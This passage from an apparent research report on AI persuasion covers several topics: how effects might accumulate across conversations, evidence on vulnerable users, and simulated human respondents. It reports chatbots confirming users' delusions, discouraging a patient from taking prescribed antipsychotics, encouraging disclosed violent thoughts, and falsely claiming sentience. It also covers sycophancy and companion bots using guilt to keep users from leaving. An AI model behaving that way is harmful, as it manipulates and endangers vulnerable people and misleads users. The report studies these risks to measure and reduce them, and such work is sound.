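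This answer is impossible because $d$ must shrink as people run out of room to move. In a more realistic version, each conversation closes a fixed share of the remaining distance. If someone starts at 50 and the AI tries to move them to 100, closing 16% of the distance gives the same 8 points the first time. Their total shift then levels off at 12 points if 40% of it survives between conversations and at 33 points if 90% does.

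The slow fading after the first month also matters. If 14% of each 8-point effect lasted indefinitely, each conversation would leave about 1.1 points and thirty would leave 34, well above the 13-point limit that the simple model gives when $r$ is 0.4. Nobody has shown that these remnants add up, but a small lasting effect is more important for a frequent user than for someone who talks to the AI once.

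The model also assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. Later conversations would add less if people got used to the AI's arguments or learned to distrust it, and more if they came to trust it more. With 40% of the effect remaining from one conversation to the next, even modest changes in what each conversation adds lead to very different totals.

| Strength of each new conversation | After 1 | After 10 | After 30 |
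|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 20% weaker each time | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 5% stronger each time | 8 | 20 | 53 |

A system that adapts to its user could also become more persuasive by learning which arguments work on that person. It might change tactics whenever the user became resistant, so getting used to one style of argument would not necessarily protect the user.

### Growing resistance during a session

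The clearest evidence that persuasion can weaken with repetition comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid participants to answer ten two-choice questions correctly while a persuader argued for one of the answers. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers randomly assigned it to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Compliance was the share of questions on which participants chose the answer the persuader argued for.

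On the first question, compliance was about 13 percentage points higher with Claude than with a human. Compliance with Claude then fell by about one point per question, while compliance with human persuaders stayed level. In a second experiment, compliance with DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the human level and fell by 0.8 points per question.

Most of the decline occurred when the AI argued for wrong answers. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question in those cases, compared with a non-significant 0.5 points when it argued for right answers. Participants seem to have learned that the AI was unreliable. Their compliance was 60.5% after a question where Claude argued for the wrong answer and they remained highly confident of the right one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This comparison is not randomised, and people who resist one bad argument may be harder to mislead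 in general. But the same comparison showed almost no difference with human persuaders, which makes that explanation less likely.

Repetitive style might also contribute. Liu and colleagues report 5.3 repeated rhetorical features per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans, but they advise caution because a language model did the counting.

The AI's unreliability was unusually easy to notice in the quiz because about half its advice was wrong and participants often knew the answer. Someone discussing pension reform has no such check, and participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. People might also come to trust a deployed assistant that gives them good advice on cooking and spreadsheets for months, and it could misuse that trust on one political issue. People can become resistant within a session, as they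 did in the quiz, but they may not when the AI is usually right.

### Trials of chatbot use over several weeks

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). According to its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants came from CloudResearch and received $100 for finishing. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal matters, other assigned topics or anything they liked. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

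*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a later simulation study, summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

Across all conditions, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers point out that every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a seven-day study of companion chatbots, supports this concern. Loneliness fell in its control group too, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. Only the further difference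 between the groups, significant on four of the seven days, is evidence that the chatbot reduced loneliness.

A 2026 successor, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, does have a group without AI. Researchers recruited 1,400 American adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI (one that flatters and agrees), a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal situations in which they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The outcomes included intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people and preferring AI to humans for advice. A change in whom people ask for advice could affect later persuasion by altering how often they hear arguments from the AI and from other people.

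### Liking, reliance and belief over a month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative long trial for the accumulation model. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. They adjusted the AI's internal activity to make some versions "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion and talk about themselves, and others cold and formal.

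After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A test with one session would have made the lasting difference look almost three times as large as it was.

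Some signs of attachment grew over the same period. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose about two points a week, though most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the AI. The researchers had also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Reliance on the AI, which included wanting to discuss problems with it and acting on its advice, was 7 points higher in the personal group after one week and 10 points higher after four.

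These outcomes are relevant to the assumption that $d$ stays constant, although they are not persuasion effects. Fading appeal might make people pay less attention to the AI's arguments, while growing reliance might make them more willing to accept its advice. Appeal faded and reliance grew in the same trial, so it is unclear from the results whether a persuasive message would work better or worse in week four than in week one.

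The trial did find an effect on one belief, that AI systems really are conscious. After a month, participants who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 4.9 points higher on a scale of this belief than those who had talked to cold ones. In another trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 other people had only one conversation each, and the difference a month later was 0.9 points and not significant. The researchers conclude that the belief shifts only after repeated interaction.

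Accumulation could plausibly explain this pattern, but so could timing. People in the month-long trial answered very soon after talking to the AI, while those in the other trial answered a month after their single conversation. If a single conversation raised this belief by 4.9 points and the effect then mostly faded, the results would look much the same without any accumulation. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would also have needed to measure the belief immediately after the single conversation.

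The trial also gives a limited test of adaptation. The AI had access to its earlier conversations with the participant in only half of the design. Participants noticed the memory, but it had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI. This agrees with the very small benefit of personal information in the British persuasion experiments. But in both cases, the AI did not learn from a person's reactions which arguments changed that person's mind. An AI trained to do so could behave quite differently from one that only remembers past conversations.

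### Four weeks on the same topic

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation in the model, because participants discussed the same subject repeatedly. Each participant, an Italian adult, had four weekly conversations of ten turns with the same AI model about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After every session, participants reported how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The public dataset contains 3,080 conversations with 770 people.

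These data cannot be used to estimate a persuasion effect. The researchers told the AI to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and not to let them change the subject, but did not give it a position to promote, so a reported change of opinion could be in any direction. The study also had no control group, so a decline in conviction over the four weeks might come from the AI, from events in the news or from having to defend the same view four times.

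Drop-out is a further problem. Carrillo and colleagues kept only the 29% of 2,644 registrants who completed all four sessions and passed the quality checks. People who found the AI irritating or unpersuasive may well have left early. The remaining participants could then appear more receptive than the original group even if nobody's receptiveness had changed.

Kalla's eight-week covert experiment did have a control group, and it found an effect near zero. But the policy may rarely have come up, so this result doesn't show whether persuasion accumulates either.

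### Measuring accumulation directly

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the effects of separate conversations add up. Researchers would give every participant two conversations, one week apart, randomly decide whether each was persuasive or neutral, and measure everyone's opinion after the second. The table gives the expected effects compared with a group that had two neutral conversations.

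| First week | Second week | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Persuasive | $d$ |
| Persuasive | Neutral | $rd$ |
| Persuasive | Persuasive | $d + rd$, if the second conversation works as well as the first |

With $d$ at 8 points and $r$ at 0.4, the last group should move by 11.2 points. A smaller effect would suggest that people had become resistant or had less room left to move, and a larger one would suggest growing trust or a system that had learned from the first conversation.

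This test needs a large sample because it combines the averages of four groups. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 500 people, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a departure of about 5 points from the expected total. Detecting a departure of 2.5 points would take 2,000 people per group. Adjusting for people's initial ratings would reduce the number of people needed, while drop-out between the two weeks would increase it.

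## Evidence on vulnerable users

A person is vulnerable here when an influence is unusually likely to mislead or harm them. Vulnerability depends on the person, the moment and the topic. Someone with bipolar disorder may judge a pension reform as well as anyone for most of the year, but quit a job during a manic episode because a chatbot encouraged it. A newly bereaved man may be easy to mislead about contacting the dead but not about his taxes. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that such vulnerabilities combine with heavy use and chatbot traits such as sycophancy to produce delusional ideas.

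A person's vulnerability can change within a week, and the size of the persuasion effect changes with it. A questionnaire that panel members filled in when they signed up would miss most of these changes in vulnerability.

### Who is missing from study panels

| Form of vulnerability | Why panels miss it |
|---|---|
| Youth | By rule, because the panels recruit adults |
| Suicidal crisis | By ethics, because researchers cannot expose someone in crisis to a manipulative chatbot, and by self-selection |
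| Acute psychosis or mania | By self-selection, and by ethics if the person cannot give valid consent |
| Cognitive decline | By self-selection, and by attention and comprehension checks |
| Isolation | Panels include isolated people, but researchers often don't ask about it |
| Financial distress | Panels include people in debt, but the experiments put only small sums at stake |

Several of these filters appear in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which tested tactics, such as guilt, that a companion chatbot might use to stop people from leaving. The researchers paid 1,178 people $3 each for a 15-minute chat and dropped 17 who failed a comprehension question. Dropping them is good practice in a survey, but it also removes anyone too confused to follow the instructions.

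Clinical samples also miss the most acute cases. In *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia*, a trial that did not involve chatbots, 92 of the 373 people referred declined to take part or were too unstable in their clinician's opinion. Screening questions depend on what people are willing to disclose. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

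The people missing from panels do use AI systems. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reports on a study which found that almost half of the adults with severe psychological distress who use generative AI use it for help with their mental health.

### Case reports of delusions

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) has the unusual advantage of drawing on a chat transcript that the patient provided. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT about his spiritual awakening. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down the possibility of mania, even after he had reached hospital.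 It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug his doctors had prescribed, which he declined, citing the chatbot's advice.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are more likely to have caused the episode, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The patient's refusal of treatment is better evidence that the chatbot influenced him, because he gave its advice as a reason. But he stopped taking the same drug some weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time without that advice.

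The patient also wrote that he had come to trust AI after using it reliably at home and at work for several years. If so, ordinary use had made him more receptive during the crisis, and no single-session experiment can reproduce this effect of long-term use.

Other cases differ in their timing and in what else could explain them. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages.

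| Case | When the chatbot use took place | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Morrin | The transcript begins after the drug use | Several drugs, almost no sleep |
| Aquilina | The chat log begins three months before she reached hospital | Fever, cold symptoms, a week of total insomnia |
| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | His heavy use followed the diagnosis of psychosis | The psychosis itself, which had improved little after six weeks of medication |

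The girl's case best fits the idea that a chatbot can start a delusion, because the messages came well before the hospital visit. The young man was already ill, so the chatbot could at most have prolonged or worsened his illness. Shah and Morrin also mention an earlier patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. The chatbot may have caused that illness, but through bromide poisoning rather than by reinforcing a delusion.

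A case report can show what a chatbot wrote and the order of events, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Collecting more reports doesn't necessarily help. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* has a table that lists the literature as numbered cases, but one of them is an expert commentary and another is a review.

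Health records depend less on which stories reach a journal or newspaper. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients' records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots. In 38 of them, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

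Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so 38 in 54,000 is not a rate of harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, expects that many more cases went undetected. The balance between 38 and 32 is also uncertain, because psychiatrists are probably more likely to record that a chatbot features in a delusion than that it explained a diagnosis well.

### Chat logs from people who report harm

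The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained complete logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, some of them through the Human Line Project. They used a language model to sort the 391,562 messages using 28 codes they had written.

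Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed some marker of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

The researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the percentages describe such conversations but not how common they are. The percentages also don't show that sycophancy caused the harm. Showing that would require, at minimum, the same percentages for heavy users who stayed well, which might also be above 80%.

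*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses the order of messages in these conversations to study who influenced whom. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits far better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. This would be expected if the chatbot's replies reinforce the delusion, but a worsening illness could produce the same pattern. The chatbot responds to everything the user has written, including hints that the study's coding missed, so its reply can help predict the user's next message without having influenced it.

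### How often providers detect signs of crisis

Developers can look for signs of distress across all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common these signs are in an average week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) contains no new rates, but the number of users has grown, reaching more than one billion a week in September 2026 according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column applies the 2025 rates to one billion users.

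| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number in one billion |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The same user can appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 0.025% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.02% of all users correctly and 0.05% wrongly, which adds up to the published 0.07%, but five in seven of the people flagged would be false alarms. The true figure could also be higher than 0.07% if the detector misses many cases.

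The yearly total also can't be worked out from a weekly rate alone. In a stable group of users, a weekly rate of 0.07% means that 0.07% show signs over a year if they are the same people every week, or about 3.6% if they are different people each week.

These figures show how common psychosis and suicidality are among chatbot users, but not how much chatbots contribute to them. Some people become psychotic or suicidal for other reasons and then talk to a chatbot. The figures still help in judging whether panel results apply to users, because they show that some users are in states that are rare among panel participants.

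OpenAI published the rates along with changes to its model. In difficult mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model Shah and Morrin's patient had used. Part of the clinical literature is therefore about a model that behaves worse than its successors.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values.

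A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs about reality, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. The model also rated the user's vulnerability, from stable to acute crisis. Where the potential was at least moderate, it looked for evidence that the distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

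| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | At least 0.5% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | At least 0.5% | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | At least 0.9% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

(The figures in the first column of percentages come from the number of conversations the researchers analysed in depth.)

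Users showed severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and the more often that potential seemed to have led to actual distortion. Disempowerment potential was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

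This is the best evidence so far that disempowerment and vulnerability occur together in ordinary use, but it is only a correlation. The same model rated both from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could raise both ratings. Severe distress may also give people more reason to ask for the kind of help that counts as disempowering.

The ratings are not very precise either. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this is a lenient test. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening model also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

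Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably lower limits, since most people who act on bad advice never return to report it. This is reasonable for distortion that occurred during or after a conversation, but less clear for distortion that Claude caused, because someone who thanks Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy may have already believed in it. The researchers also counted conversations rather than people. Privacy rules prevented them from following one user through several conversations, so they cannot distinguish a thousand people who each had one bad conversation from fifty who each had twenty.

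Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a conversation was harmless, and training models to increase it could be dangerous.

### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Much of what the public has heard about harm to minors comes from lawsuits. According to an app company's summary of the court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026.

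In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI companion chatbot caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed to discovery, where the two sides exchange evidence. The parties later settled, and the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case in October 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt the same month, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

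*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from one week in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These complaints are allegations, and in its February update OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

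Legal complaints describe the worst outcomes from the plaintiffs' side, so counting them does not measure how often harm occurs. They could still lead to useful evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. Settlements usually come before the claims and evidence are tested at trial.

### What panels can say about vulnerability

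Panels can at least show whether milder forms of vulnerability change a chatbot's effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but participants who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. The control group did not show this pattern.

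Experiments on healthy people can also isolate a mechanism. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with help from an AI. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but no closer to finding the rule. This looks like a mild version of what the case reports describe, but an over-confident guess in a puzzle is very different from a delusion.

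Extending a result from mild to extreme vulnerability requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship. *Technological folie à deux* describes a feedback loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's reply, and the reply then strengthens the belief. Suppose the first push moves a person's belief by 4 points, and that each shift produces a further shift $g$ times as large. The total is

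$$4 + 4g + 4g^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-g}, \qquad 0 \le g < 1.$$

Suppose vulnerability $v$ is scored from 0 to 10 and $g = 0.09v$. A panel's members score from 0 to 4. A researcher who fits a straight line to their results would predict the following effects.

| Vulnerability | True effect | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | **40.0** | **9.5** |

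Within the panel, the line is never wrong by more than 0.2 points, which no realistic experiment would detect. For the most vulnerable people it is wrong by 30 points. If $g$ reached 1, the loop would have no finite limit until the person ran out of scale. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $g$ in people who are ill.)

Panel studies could also overstate how much AI systems persuade vulnerable users. Clinicians define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to contrary evidence, so the chatbots that talked participants out of conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues might have no effect on a user's delusions.

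Chatbots may also behave differently with vulnerable users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots behaved more worryingly with simulated users who had a mental illness than with simulated healthy ones. If the same happens with real people, vulnerable users and panel members receive different treatments even when they use the same model, and reweighting cannot correct for that. Training on user feedback might widen the difference.

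### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. Among a billion users, that is 100,000 people. If a panel of 3,000 were a random sample of those users, the chance that it contained none of the people who would be harmed is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74.$$

If one person in 10,000 is susceptible, about three in four studies of 3,000 people would find no harm because nobody susceptible took part. When researchers observe no cases among 3,000 people, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, which is compatible with a million harmed users in a billion. A panel would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible person.

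One serious episode during a study would not show that the chatbot caused it. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would have such an episode during the study without the chatbot, and that the chatbot doubles this rate. A randomised trial would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations assume that susceptible people join panels as readily as anyone else. If they never join, the overlap assumption fails and researchers can only bound the persuasion effect for that group.

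To study rare outcomes, epidemiologists often compare the past exposures of people who have an illness with those of similar people who don't. Researchers could use this method to check whether patients with a first episode of psychosis had used chatbots more heavily beforehand than matched patients with other conditions. This would require far fewer people than a trial. But early symptoms can themselves lead to heavy use, as seems to have happened to the 19-year-old, so the researchers would need dated chat logs as well as patients' memories.

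### Benefits and the missing comparison group

Critics of the case reports object that without a comparison group, nobody knows whether vulnerable users would have done better without a chatbot. They are right that the reports can't establish causation. Some users may have been helped, and there is some evidence of benefit.

Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot for American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The trial shows that researchers can safely recruit and randomise people with clinical symptoms, which those who use general-public panels rarely attempt. People on a waiting list receive no substitute, so the benefit may come partly from regular attention or the expectation of getting better. The result also applies to a chatbot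 built for therapy, not to a general assistant used during a manic episode. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was unimpressed by the trials so far and wanted chatbots to be tested as rigorously as other treatments.

Other evidence of benefit is weaker. Moen (2026), in *is it safe to talk to chatgpt about your mental health?*, cites a finding that 92.7% of young users considered a chatbot's advice helpful, but Sharma and colleagues found that people also rate disempowering conversations highly. Anthropic reports that users typically express more positive feelings as supportive conversations with Claude go on, and takes this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But a person in a manic episode may also sound more positive as a chatbot agrees with them.

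A well-run trial could show an average benefit from a chatbot that seriously harms some users. Suppose that among every 10,000 users, the chatbot prevents a crisis for three and causes one for another. The trial would show two fewer crises per 10,000 people. Among a billion users, the chatbot would prevent 300,000 crises and cause 100,000. The trial's averages would not reveal the harm to those 100,000 people unless researchers had measured whatever distinguishes them from the people the chatbot helps.

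## Simulated people and learned models of human response

Researchers cannot ethically test a manipulative chatbot on people in a suicidal crisis. With a good enough model of how people respond, a developer could run the test on simulated people instead. Formal verification, the attempt to prove facts about a system in advance, also needs such a model, because any proof about users' beliefs depends on assumptions about how a given message affects a given reader.

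These models come in two forms. In one, a language model plays the user. The researcher describes a person, say a 54-year-old nurse who opposes a pension reform, has the model answer questions as that person, shows it the persuasive message and asks the questions again. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces the idea to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who used demographic descriptions to make an early model, GPT-3, reproduce the distribution of opinions in an American election survey.

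The other form is a predictor trained on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on individual answers from a dataset of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments.

### Predicting average effects

The best results are for average effects in survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on national samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many different Americans under each experimental condition, and took the difference in answers between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as good as that of human forecasters.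 Some of the published results may have been in GPT-4's training data, but *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that it could also predict the results of unpublished studies.

The research has since appeared in *Nature*. The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, which is compatible with the high correlation.

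Predictions for experiments outside surveys are harder to judge. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, but the model may have read some of those papers. It was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

An experiment on climate attitudes suggests that researchers can't correct simulated effects by simply halving them, because simulations don't always double the effect. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, gave 1,129 Americans either a fixed text or a chat of up to five rounds. They repeated the experiment with language models playing the same people, and again with invented people. The table gives examples of the changes, as percentages of each scale.

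| Outcome | Real people | Models playing the same people | Models playing invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The models simulating real people overstated the change by a factor of about 3.5 on the first outcome and nearly 16 on the second, so no single correction would fix both. The third outcome should not have changed, because a short chat can't change how much plastic someone has been using. Real people's answers stayed the same, but the simulated participants revised theirs by about a fifth of the scale, perhaps because the conversation had made clear which answer was virtuous.

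Doudkin and colleagues had also used 15,000 simulated participants to decide which persuasion strategies to test on people. The simulations led them to drop a strategy based on scientific information, and the four they kept had very little effect on real participants. The British experiments of 2025 covered different issues, but facts and evidence worked best in them, so the simulations may well have ruled out the best strategy.

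### Individuals, subgroups and other countries

A model can get the average response right even if it is wrong about nearly everyone, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, checked models' predictions person by person. They asked 391 British members of Prolific for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. They then had six language models play each participant, given that person's starting opinion, demographic details and personality scores.

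Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average final opinion, but their typical error for an individual was 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Real participants often kept their opinion and moved further when they changed it, whereas the models made small changes more often. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were essentially unrelated to the participants' rankings.

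Even this performance depended on the models being given people's starting opinions. When the models had to estimate those opinions from the rest of the profile, all six got them wrong and then got the final opinions wrong too. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Those details barely predicted how the real participants' opinions changed either, so adding more detail about someone's age, job and temperament is unlikely to fix an inaccurate simulation of persuasion.

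Models also differ from people in which arguments persuade them. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found little agreement between models and people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than people did. A simulated user with that bias could make a system that persuades through fear or guilt look safer than it is.

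Accuracy also varies across groups. According to Bickley, GPT-4 did broadly well across American demographic groups in the *Nature* study, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The problem is worse across countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that placed them among Catholic European countries on a map of the world's values. The simulated answers also varied much less within each population than real ones did. This is a serious defect for studying vulnerability, because the people of most concern are far from the average.

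Some researchers instead build a "digital twin", a model given one person's earlier answers. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study that found these twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they copy.

### Predicting answers and predicting effects

A model can predict very accurately what people will say without predicting how a conversation changes their opinions. Suppose starting opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a persuasive chat, given to a random half of a panel, raises each recipient's rating by exactly 10 points. A model that adds 5 points to every starting opinion, whether or not the person had the chat, predicts that the chat has no effect. Its predictions are off by 5 points for everybody, but the variance of the final ratings is $20^2 + 5^2 = 425$, of which the model explains 400, or 94%.

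Training on randomised experiments fixes this mistake, because the model has to account for the difference between conditions. The model can still fit every answer on the panel and be wrong about other people. Suppose the chat moves people who trust AI by 12 points and everyone else by 2, and that on this panel everyone under 40 trusts AI and nobody older does. A model that attributes the difference to age would fit the panel as well as one that attributes it to trust, but it would be wrong about older people who trust AI.

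| | Panel, under 40 | Panel, 40 and over | Users aged 40 and over who trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model based on age | 12 | 2 | **2** |
| Model based on trust | 12 | 2 | **12** |
| True effect | 12 | 2 | **12** |

Both models fit the panel perfectly, and more data from the panel could not show which is right. If all of a system's users trust AI and three-quarters of them are 40 or over, the age model predicts an average effect of 4.5 points when the true effect is 12. A researcher who adjusts for age using the transport formula gets the same wrong answer, but has to include age in a diagram, where others can see the assumption and object to it. With a large neural network, it is hard to tell which trait the predictions depend on.

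### What a model inherits from its data

Kolluri and colleagues tested their strongest model on studies it had not seen, and found that training had brought its predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's real answers. This is good evidence that such predictors can generalise to new questions, but not that they can generalise to new kinds of people, because the participants in the unseen studies had also volunteered for social science experiments. If none of the 400,491 people took part during a manic episode, the model's predictions for people in that state are untested.

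General language models have an advantage here because they have learned from far more than experiments. Their training text probably includes accounts by people who have been through psychosis or a suicidal crisis, so they might capture something that panels miss. But to check this, researchers would need data on how people in those states respond to chatbots, and they are using a simulation because they lack that data.

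Where some human data exist, researchers can use simulations without having to trust them. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, recommend adding model predictions to a randomised experiment as extra measurements. In a simple version, the estimate is

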